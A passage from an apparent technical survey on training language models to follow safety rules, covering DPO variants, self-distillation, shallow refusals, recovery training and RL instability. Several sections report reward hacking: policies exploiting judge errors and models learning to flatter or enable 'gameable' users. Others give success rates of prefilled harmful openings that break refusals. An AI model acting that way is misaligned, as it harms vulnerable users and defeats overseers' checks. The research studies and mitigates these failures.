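The proposed fix is to train only on the pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping the lowest 5% raised refusal rates above their starting level, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but improved refusals less than filtering did. Most of the low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer, so a developer could get some of the benefit without calculating scores by pairing each violation with a compliant answer.

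Online training is less prone to this failure. Two refusals receive the same rule reward, so that reward does not cause RLOO or GRPO to lower the probability of one of them. A style reward might still favour one refusal over the other, but if harmful answers then became more common, the policy would sample them and receive low rewards.

### Adding safety labels to DPO

Several versions of DPO use a safety label for each answer to prevent the most helpful violation from winning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a family of them from the reward R − C · s, where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and C is a fixed penalty. One member of the family is an existing method called SafeDPO. It changes the data and the loss as follows:

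- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.
- If a safe answer beats an unsafe one, use the loss −log σ(m − C), so that training keeps pushing the two apart until the margin is well above C.

At the start of training with SafeDPO, a pair of safe answers has a gradient weight of σ(0) = 0.5. With C = 5, a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer has a weight of σ(5), or about 0.99. SafeDPO's weight can't rise above 1, but BSO, the researchers' own method, lets it grow further when the policy still favours the unsafe answer.

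Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 27,000 SafeRLHF pairs. BSO scored better on helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO and the online method Safe RLHF. This seems to conflict with PPO's lead in Xu and colleagues' tests, but these models were smaller, and the result depends on how well the researchers tuned Safe RLHF. The penalty C also needed tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, C = 30 gave the best balance, while values of 40 and above made answers less helpful and less safe.

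The proof that BSO finds the best safe policy assumes that the data cover every possible answer, which isn't true in the three-answer example. The dataset also keeps pairs in which both answers are safe. These can be two similar refusals, so the labels don't rule out likelihood displacement.

### How close each method comes to the best possible reward

These comparisons rank methods against each other, but they don't show how much improvement was possible. Researchers at Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward that any method could reach for a given KL divergence from the reference model. They prove that the best policy's gain in reward equals

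β · [ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ]

A developer can estimate this gain before training by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(R/β). In the ibuprofen example at β = 1, each of the seven compliant answers has a weight of 2.72 and the violation has a weight of 1. The weighted average reward is 0.95, compared with 0.875 without weights, so the largest possible gain at that β is 0.075.

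Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close four methods came to the limit on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They trained Zephyr-7B and scored its answers with a reward model for safety. Best-of-N, which DeepMind used to choose among Sparrow's answers, generates N candidates per prompt and requires no further training. The table gives each method's largest gain in average reward at a KL divergence of up to 9.14 and, for the trained methods, the result of the worst settings tried.

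| Method | Best gain | Share of the limit | Gain with the worst settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | – |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | – |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 1.886 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.918 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.512 |

GRPO was much less sensitive to its settings than PPO, but its lead over PPO is too small to show which is better. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and measured the gain over the whole range of KL divergences, PPO did better every time.

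DPO was at a disadvantage because it was trained on preference pairs and never received scores from the reward model used to evaluate it. Its best run also used the lowest learning rate and the lowest β in the search, so a wider search might have found a better one. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, DPO's best gain (0.218) was about the same as PPO's (0.214). GRPO's gain was 0.282, and the limit was 0.387.

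Best-of-N came closest to the limit on both tasks, but at high KL divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to get close. That is impractical for a deployed model, although a developer could use a smaller N, such as Sparrow's eight. A high reward also doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rules. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a reward model is inaccurate, the harm from its errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

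### Supervised training on the model's own safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs only good answers, without rejected ones to compare them with. The answers often come from a larger model, but they may differ from anything the trained model would write. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the model write its own training data:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
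2. Have a frozen copy of the model write its reasoning and answer.
3. Have the same copy answer harmless prompts without the instruction.
4. Discard every answer that a safety classifier judges unsafe.
5. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction.

The last step teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without an instruction to do so. Lee and colleagues prove that, among all distributions of answers that pass the classifier, the model's own filtered answers have the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This is the same target as Dymetman's filtered model. The instruction to refuse moves the data away from that target because it changes the mix of safe answers to harmful prompts, but it produces many more refusals.

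The researchers compared this method, ThinkSafe, with two forms of online training, GRPO and on-policy self-distillation, on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO's reward combined a safety classifier's score with a check of the answer's format. In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote answers during training, and a frozen copy given the refusal instruction supplied target probabilities for every token. The average safety error includes needless refusals, as in Chen and colleagues' tests of GRPO. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

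| Training | Average safety error | Reasoning score | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

ThinkSafe had a lower safety error than GRPO in about a seventh of the time, with a small loss in reasoning performance. Adding a KL term, which keeps the model's token probabilities close to the original model's on harmless prompts, recovered most of that loss.

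Part of ThinkSafe's lead may come from the refusal instruction. GRPO had to find safe answers without it, which is difficult on prompts where nearly every sample is unsafe. Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, the average safety error was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on this filtered data and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

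Training on the model's own answers also protected its other abilities. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, but by only 0.5 points after training on safety data it wrote itself.

ThinkSafe's results can be roughly compared with Chen and colleagues' GRPO results on two larger models, because both groups reported the same starting error rates on the same four tests. ThinkSafe had a lower average error on Qwen3-8B, but its 19.1% average on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was slightly worse than GRPO's. On the DeepSeek model, ThinkSafe training left more harmful answers than GRPO, but the model refused only 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with a quarter after GRPO.

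ThinkSafe requires a model that can already recognise harmful requests, and a model without earlier safety training may not be able to. ThinkSafe tested only single questions, not longer conversations. It also measured harmful answers with the same classifier that had filtered the training data, so violations the classifier misses could remain in the training data and go uncounted in the measured error.

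### When an offline method is enough

Supervised training is a sensible first choice if the model follows the rule when it is in the prompt. For the ban on medical advice, a developer could put the rule before questions about personal doses, keep the answers that a rule classifier accepts, and train the model on those questions and answers with the rule removed. The same dataset should include ordinary questions about drugs, with informative answers, to limit over-refusal.

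DPO becomes useful if the developer also has examples of violations and can pair each with a compliant answer, preferably from the model in training. The pairs should cover the ways the model tends to break the rule. They should also include comparisons between safe answers that differ in helpfulness, because Xu and colleagues' model became much less helpful without them. Pairs of similar refusals are best left out.

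The judge's reliability also matters. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), GRPO and DPO produced models that differed in honesty when the lie detector was imperfect.

After offline training, the developer should test the model on new prompts, including both attempts to provoke violations and harmless requests that sound similar. If violations remain, another round of offline training on fresh samples may be enough, as it was in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Online reinforcement learning is more worthwhile if new kinds of violation appear after each round, or if the model follows the rule but has become much less helpful.

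## Rare violations, and training that changes only the first words

A2C, PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO can directly correct only the violations that the policy samples. They also normally receive one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

### How often training meets a rare violation

If a policy breaks a rule once in 10,000 answers, a violation appears about once every 625 updates with a batch size of 16, which DeepMind used for Sparrow. In the toy policy with one adjustable number, at a violation rate of v and a step size of 1, the average update raises the log-odds of compliance by v(1 − v), so progress slows as violations become rare. Cutting the rate from 12.5% to 1% takes about 100 updates. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900, and from 0.1% to 0.01% about 9,000. A real model can improve faster if correcting one violation also makes similar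 ones less likely.

The choice of estimator makes only a modest difference, because a higher learning rate could largely match GRPO's larger average update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards of its answers barely vary, including with PPO. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the whole batch's gradient, so these prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

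The choice of prompts can matter far more. Suppose adversarial prompts raise the violation rate from 0.01% to 10%. A batch of 16 then contains 1.6 violations on average, and the toy policy's average update is 900 times as large. This fits the Sparrow ablation, in which adding adversarial conversations lowered the violation rate without any change to the algorithm. But ordinary users benefit only if what the model learns from adversarial prompts carries over to normal ones.

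### Sampling bad answers on purpose

Zhao and colleagues keep the prompts and change the sampling. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the answers that the policy should avoid. The second model's target gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(−c · R(x, y))

where a larger c puts more weight on low rewards. With a rule reward of 0 or 1 and c = 10, a violation that the policy produces once in 10,000 answers would make up 69% of the target's answers. The algorithm samples from the second model, reweights the samples to match the target more closely, and lowers their probability under the policy. It also makes an ordinary RLOO update on the policy's own answers.

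In a small test, the researchers trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of an output containing a listed word, usually a swear word. RLOO and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average reward and very bad outputs on two larger models, of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. It needs two sets of samples per step, so for a fair comparison the researchers gave it half as many policy updates as the standard methods. With weaker KL penalties, where the policy still had much to learn, the standard methods did better because of their extra updates. The second model that RePULSe uses to produce harmful text also has little to learn from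 if violations are very rare at the start, and a developer has to keep that model secure.

Safe behaviour can also be too rare to learn. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models with GRPO in simple grid worlds. In one, the models headed straight for the goal and never tried the safe route around a penalised square, so training could not reinforce that route. Increasing the model's size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters didn't help.

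### When earlier safety training limits what the policy samples

The sampling limit can also protect a model from a flawed reward, because training can't reinforce harmful answers that the policy never gives. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with GRPO on 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the users and rewarded answers according to how satisfied each user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for something harmful or agreement with their politics. Safe answers could also earn high rewards from these users, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

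The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were to gameable users than to other users, and used the largest gap during training. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size. A negative figure means that larger models tended to exploit gameable users less.

| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drinking | −0.84 |
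| General advice chatbot | Encouraging a harmful habit the user has not yet started | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Adopting the user's political views | +0.72 |

In the therapy setting, Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the larger models' restraint to safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, so size alone did not prevent exploitative behaviour. But chat models differ from these base models in more than safety training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect.

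Each run generated 3,000 answers, half of them to gameable users. A harmful strategy with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had only a 14% chance of appearing in those 1,500 answers. Yet a model's first answers poorly predicted what it would learn. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion model ended up more exploitative than the two smaller models.

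To explain the reversal, the researchers gradually made the general advice setting more like the therapy setting. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after they also said explicitly that the user was vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at detecting that a user wants approval. The political result is the least certain of the three, since removing one model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

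### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Even when training does sample violations, it may change only a small part of how the model answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models by measuring the KL divergence between each pair's next-token probabilities at every position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

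A model can easily earn a high safety reward by changing how its answers begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with one of several short refusals, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. This worked without safety training because the base model had already learned how a refusal usually continues.

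The weakness appears when an answer starts badly. A policy might begin its answer to the ibuprofen question with "You should take" only 0.1% of the time, but name a dose in 90% of those answers. Its violation rate would be only 0.09%, even though it has barely learned to stop after a bad opening. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

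Qi and colleagues connect this to the sampling limit. Once a policy almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples a bad opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow. Human-written examples don't make up for this, because people seldom write an answer that starts to comply and then refuses. The chat models had been through both supervised training and RLHF, so the measurements don't show which stage made the change so shallow.

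### Three explanations based on gradients

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training signal is weaker for tokens later in the answer. They reason that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the answer, while later tokens affect fewer predictions and depend on a longer context.

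To look for incomplete training, Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that were more probable under a base model than under a chat model. Early in an answer, there were about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. Later in the answer, the counts fell to about 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words. Penalising them during generation cut the rate of harmful continuations after a bad start from 47.5% to 0.2%.

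This shows that the differences between the two models are useful for safety, but is only indirect evidence about gradients. Because probabilities sum to one, any change from the base model makes some tokens less likely, so a high count may just mean that training changed a lot. The comparison also used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may be unrelated to safety training.

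Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation that applies directly to the policy gradient. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. The contribution of token t to the gradient of expected harm is

E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and E averages over the beginnings that the policy itself writes. A position matters only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

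Suppose the model has written "for your back, you could take" and has a 20% chance of naming a dose next. The next token determines whether the answer breaks the rule, so the gradient there can be large. Once the model has written "400 mg", the answer breaks the rule whatever follows. The reward is then constant, so its average contribution to the gradient of the remaining tokens is zero, by the same proof as for a baseline. Young calls the point after which nothing can change the verdict the "harm horizon".

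For a refusal, the horizon may come within the first few words, but an answer about ibuprofen can start harmlessly and break the rule halfway through. The theory predicts that training changes the model where violations are decided, which need not be at the start. It assumes a fixed, known measure of harm and covers only single answers, and Young reports no experiments. If a judge gives credit for stopping after a bad start, later tokens still affect the reward. But a beginning that the policy writes once in 10,000 answers counts for only 1/10,000 of the average.

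*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points instead to how predictable a refusal is once it has begun. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. If the base model gives "I cannot" a probability of 2% and each later word of the refusal a probability of 99%, the gradient is large for the opening words and almost zero for the rest.

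Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not online reinforcement learning, and assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama base models and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the gradient is still about half its maximum, so predictability better explains why the signal on later tokens would be weaker than why it would be missing.

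### Training the model to recover

If a policy rarely starts a harmful answer on its own, the developer can supply the start. Qi and colleagues prepared 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to give the refusal after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in half of the examples, and from the start in the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests to protect the model's general quality.

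After this training, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when a response began with five bad tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. The model's win rate on a general test of instruction following fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues extended the training to cover bad passages at any point in an answer. For each example, they tried 32 positions and trained on the one from which the model most strongly favoured a harmful continuation. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully after a bad passage of 50 tokens.

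| Further training | Bad passage at the start | Bad passage later in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from bad starts | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery at any position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

More ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, and learning to recover at the start carried over only partly to later positions.

The same idea works with online training. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, began some of a model's reasoning traces with text from another model. This text favoured complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The model being trained wrote the rest and was rewarded for its final answer, so it had to abandon the flawed reasoning to earn a high reward. It was trained only on the tokens it had written.

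Peng and colleagues compared this with plain DAPO on the same prompts. Averaged over two models, it raised safety scores by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that tend to trigger over-refusal. Both versions used the same algorithm, so the improvement came from the text the policy had to continue. The share and length of the flawed beginnings also affected the balance between safety and over-refusal, so developers have to tune both.

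Training can also reward the recovery itself. Young proposes a penalty that applies at every position after a prepared bad start and falls as the model becomes more likely to write a word such as "Sorry". Past the harm horizon, the best policy adds the weight of this penalty to the log-odds of such a word. With a weight of 5, a probability of 1% becomes 60%. If the weight shrinks by 1% per token, the probability at the hundredth token is about 6%. Young acknowledges that stopping in the middle of an answer may sometimes be worse than finishing it with more context.

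For models that reason before answering, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward that also scores the reasoning. On harmful prompts, the reward multiplies the reasoning's safety score by a second score that is higher the earlier the model recognises the harmful intent, and zero if it never does.

### What a critic, larger groups or offline data can add

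A critic does little to make rare violations more common in training. In Zhao and colleagues' small test, PPO, which had a critic, stalled just as RLOO did. A critic can help identify the words responsible for a violation, but only if its predictions partway through an answer are accurate.

Token-level rewards are a more direct way to assign credit. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward models that score each token, but notes that labelled data for training them are scarce. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) needs no such labels because it divides an answer's score among its sentences, then divides each sentence's score among its tokens. If a sentence that names a dose scores −1, the number might receive −0.7 and the other tokens might share the remaining −0.3. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) adjusts GRPO's advantages according to how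 a change at each token would affect the reward model's score. Both methods target general human preferences, so they are weak evidence about bans.

More accurate credit assignment would not necessarily extend the effect of safety training beyond a response's first words. By Young's argument, perfect credit assignment would give no weight to tokens after the harm horizon, which would remove noise from those tokens but would not teach the model to recover.

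The case for larger groups is mostly arithmetic. Averaging over more answers reduces the noise on words that had no effect on the verdict, although it doesn't make violations more common. Choosing which answers to train on may matter more than group size. Eshuijs and colleagues point to an earlier study that generated 160 answers and trained on only the ten best and ten worst, which gives a rare answer with an extreme reward much more influence. But if the reward is flawed, this selection also makes it easier to reinforce a rare harmful strategy.

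Offline data can address both limits because a developer can include violations that the policy almost never produces and show where an answer should change course. The best evidence comes from the recovery experiments of Qi and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues, since both used prepared examples.

However, a fixed dataset may not cover the mistakes the model itself makes. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher had learned safety during its initial training. A student trained on the teacher's answers could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety training. Training the student on its own answers worked better, because it then learned how the teacher would continue from beginnings the student had actually written.

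## What makes training unstable

A training run can fail even when the policy samples plenty of violations and the judge scores them correctly. Researchers use "instability" for several problems with different causes and remedies: updates that grow too large or shrink to almost nothing, a policy that settles on one high-scoring answer, a policy that exploits errors in the reward, and results that change from run to run.

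### Updates that explode or die out

An update becomes too large when a few tokens have very large gradients. The cause may be an extreme advantage, such as the −7.9 that GRPO gives a single violation among 64 answers, an extreme probability ratio, or long stretches of repetitive text. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes prompts that made the model repeat itself at length, producing gradients that threatened to destabilize training. The developers stopped generating any answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99.

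Updates can also become too small to have much effect. Most gradients in the same project were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. The Adam family of optimisers divides each gradient by a running measure of its size plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. With a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, the constant is much larger than the running measure, so the step shrinks to about a millionth of its normal size. The developers therefore lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵.

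Clipping and rescaling large gradients both limit the damage one batch can do. Larger batches and groups average out noise. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and more accurate. Normalising rewards or advantages keeps update sizes steady when the reward's range changes, but it magnifies rare scores and judging errors. A critic reduces noise only once its predictions are good.

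A collapse tends to sustain itself because the damaged policy generates the next batch of training data. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that even returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often failed to rescue a run after a collapse.

### A policy that settles on one answer

The rule reward alone does not stop the policy from drifting towards one stock refusal. Clipping slows the drift but can't prevent it, because it only limits how far each batch moves the policy from where it was at the start of that batch. A KL penalty is based on the distance from a fixed reference model, so it penalises the accumulated change.

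The clip range also affects the variety of a model's answers. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths and tested removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 10%. Removing only the lower limit, which lets training suppress tokens faster, sped up early learning, but the policy later lost variety and its reward fell. Removing only the upper limit preserved variety but gave little gain in speed, and removing both worked best. Training a model to follow a ban relies heavily on suppressing tokens, so a developer who loosens only the lower limit should watch for answers becoming uniform.

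### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

Lambert describes three ways to apply the KL penalty:

- PPO subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward before computing advantages, so a token is also charged for drift later in the answer.
- RLOO adds up the penalties and subtracts the total from the answer's reward. Every token then shares the charge for the whole answer, which adds noise.
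- GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds a term to the loss for each token. A token pays only for its own drift, even if it leads to unusual text later.

The two placements can also pull with very different strength. In the reward, the penalty contributes log(π/π₀) · ∇ log π to the gradient. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty is π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π), which contributes (1 − π₀/π) · ∇ log π. Suppose the reference model refers half of users to a pharmacist and refuses the rest, but the policy now refuses 99% of the time. Treating each answer as a single action, with β = 1 and no baseline, the penalty raises the log-odds of a referral by these amounts at a step size of 1:

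| Sampled answer | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Referral (1% of samples) | 3.87 | 48.5 |
| Refusal (99% of samples) | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.045 | 0.49 |

On average, the loss version pulls the policy back from over-refusal about 11 times as strongly. But almost all of that pull comes from one sample in a hundred, so most small batches produce almost no correction and a few produce a very large one.

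The KL penalty is better kept out of the reward in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If the penalty were included and all eight answers complied, only the penalty would make their rewards differ, and only slightly. Dividing by the spread would turn those small differences into full-sized advantages, however small β was. RLOO doesn't divide by the spread, so it avoids this problem.

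Developers who keep the penalty have to tune its coefficient, since Lian found that increasing it did not consistently help or hurt.

### Errors in the reward

Training can look stable, with reward rising smoothly, while the policy exploits errors in its judge. Suppose the judge overrates an evasive way of stating a dose by 0.5. Under the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, this error multiplies the answer's odds by exp(0.5/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. That is a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Clipping and better advantage estimates don't correct the error, and may lead the policy to exploit it sooner.

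Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the problem if the models' errors are unbiased and cancel out. The policy can still exploit any error the models share. For example, if every reward model used to enforce a ban on medical advice misses "take two of those", averaging their scores won't catch that phrase either.

*MiniMax-M1* found that its judges preferred longer answers regardless of quality, and that correcting the judges before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this. It monitored answer length during training and recalibrated the judges when answers got longer without improving. A developer training on rules could similarly have people check a sample of high-scoring answers throughout the run.

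### Stale samples and mismatched software

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, so developers speed up training by generating text with specialised software, the sampler, and computing gradients with a separate program, the trainer. This makes training off-policy in two ways. Samples become stale when the policy changes after generating them, either because the developer makes several updates per batch or runs generation and training at the same time. Samples can also be mismatched from the start, because the sampler and trainer round numbers and order additions differently.

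*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the second problem with VeXact, a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths with REINFORCE, making one update per batch, so no samples were stale. With vLLM, a standard sampler, the training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753.

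In GRPO training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, VeXact kept the reward near 0.93. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the clipping ratio used the sampler's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. Runs with two more random seeds supported the same conclusion. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual KL estimates looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so developers should compare the sampler's and trainer's probabilities directly.

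The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's as

k = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With ε = 2, the ratio is 7.3 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only 1.06 for one with a probability of 99%. Multiplying each gradient by k corrects the mismatch for that token, but rare extreme ratios make the updates very noisy. A fixed cap reduces the noise, mostly by weakening the correction for unlikely tokens.

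Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a chosen constant, so the cap tightens as p rises. This cap gave the best average score on five maths tests for each of three mixture-of-experts models. Qi and colleagues also found fixed caps harmful, since runs with a cap of 3 collapsed sooner than runs without one. The VeXact researchers came close to their mismatch-free result with a fixed cap, but they also discarded answers whose total mismatch was too large.

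Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. MiniMax computed the model's output layer at higher precision, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99 and allowed the reward to grow. Routing replay makes the trainer use the same experts as the sampler. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes the mismatch partly to noisy optimisation, and adjusts the learning rate when the average answer suddenly gets longer.

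### GSPO, CISPO and DPPO

Mixture-of-experts models also make PPO's per-token ratios unreliable after each update. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba found that one update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. A token's probability could then jump for reasons unrelated to its advantage.

Their method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length n:

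s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/n)

GSPO applies PPO's clipped objective to s, the geometric mean of the new-to-old probability ratios of an answer's tokens, so it keeps or drops the entire answer when computing the gradient. The clipping limits are much tighter than PPO's, at 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004 in the main experiment. When training penalises a 200-token answer for breaking a rule, the answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by about 6%. For a 2,000-token answer, this happens after a fall of about 45%.

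GSPO trained a mixture-of-experts model stably without routing replay, which GRPO needed, and did better on maths and programming for the same compute. In experiments in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a close variant of GSPO learned equally well with and without the importance ratio as a weight, which suggests that the benefit came from clipping whole answers rather than from the weighting.

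MiniMax's CISPO, short for clipped importance-sampled policy optimization, clips the weight on a token's gradient instead of dropping the token. The gradient is

min(ρₜ, 1 + ε) · Aₜ · ∇ log π

where ρₜ is PPO's ratio and the algorithm treats the capped weight as a constant. The developers had noticed that PPO's clipping removed rare but useful words such as "However" and "Wait" after the first of 16 updates per batch. On a maths competition test, CISPO matched DAPO with half as many training steps. But it never stops a token from moving too far.

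Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) keeps a limit but measures the change in probability directly. In its simplest version, it drops a token's gradient when

|π(yₜ) − π_old(yₜ)| > δ

and the update would move the probability further from its old value. Here π_old is the sampler's probability, and δ was 0.15 or 0.2 in most experiments. DPPO can therefore suppress a dose with a probability of 1% almost completely in one batch. It could do the same to a rare harmless phrase that the judge had wrongly flagged.

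The table shows whether training continues to push in the same direction after three changes within a 200-token answer, with the other tokens unchanged. It uses PPO limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the GSPO limits above, a CISPO cap of 3 and δ = 0.15.

| Change since sampling | PPO and GRPO | GSPO | CISPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised dose falls from 1% to 0.5% | Stops | Stops for the whole answer | Continues | Continues |
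| Rewarded start of a referral rises from 1% to 2% | Stops | Stops for the whole answer | Continues | Continues |
| Penalised start of a refusal falls from 99% to 80% | Continues | Stops for the whole answer | Continues | Stops |

To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. Methods without a limit collapsed even at very low learning rates. Blocking only the updates that had lowered a penalised token's probability by 0.5 or more prevented collapse, although these were at most 0.5% of updates. In training a ban on naming doses, the equivalent danger arises on prompts where the policy nearly always names one, because training then strongly penalises its most likely words.

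### DPPO and GRPO on preference data

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRPO on general preferences. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The same reward model scored answers in both experiments, and DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher than GRPO's in each.

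A further run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed set of alternatives:

| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | Win rate at step 150, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% |

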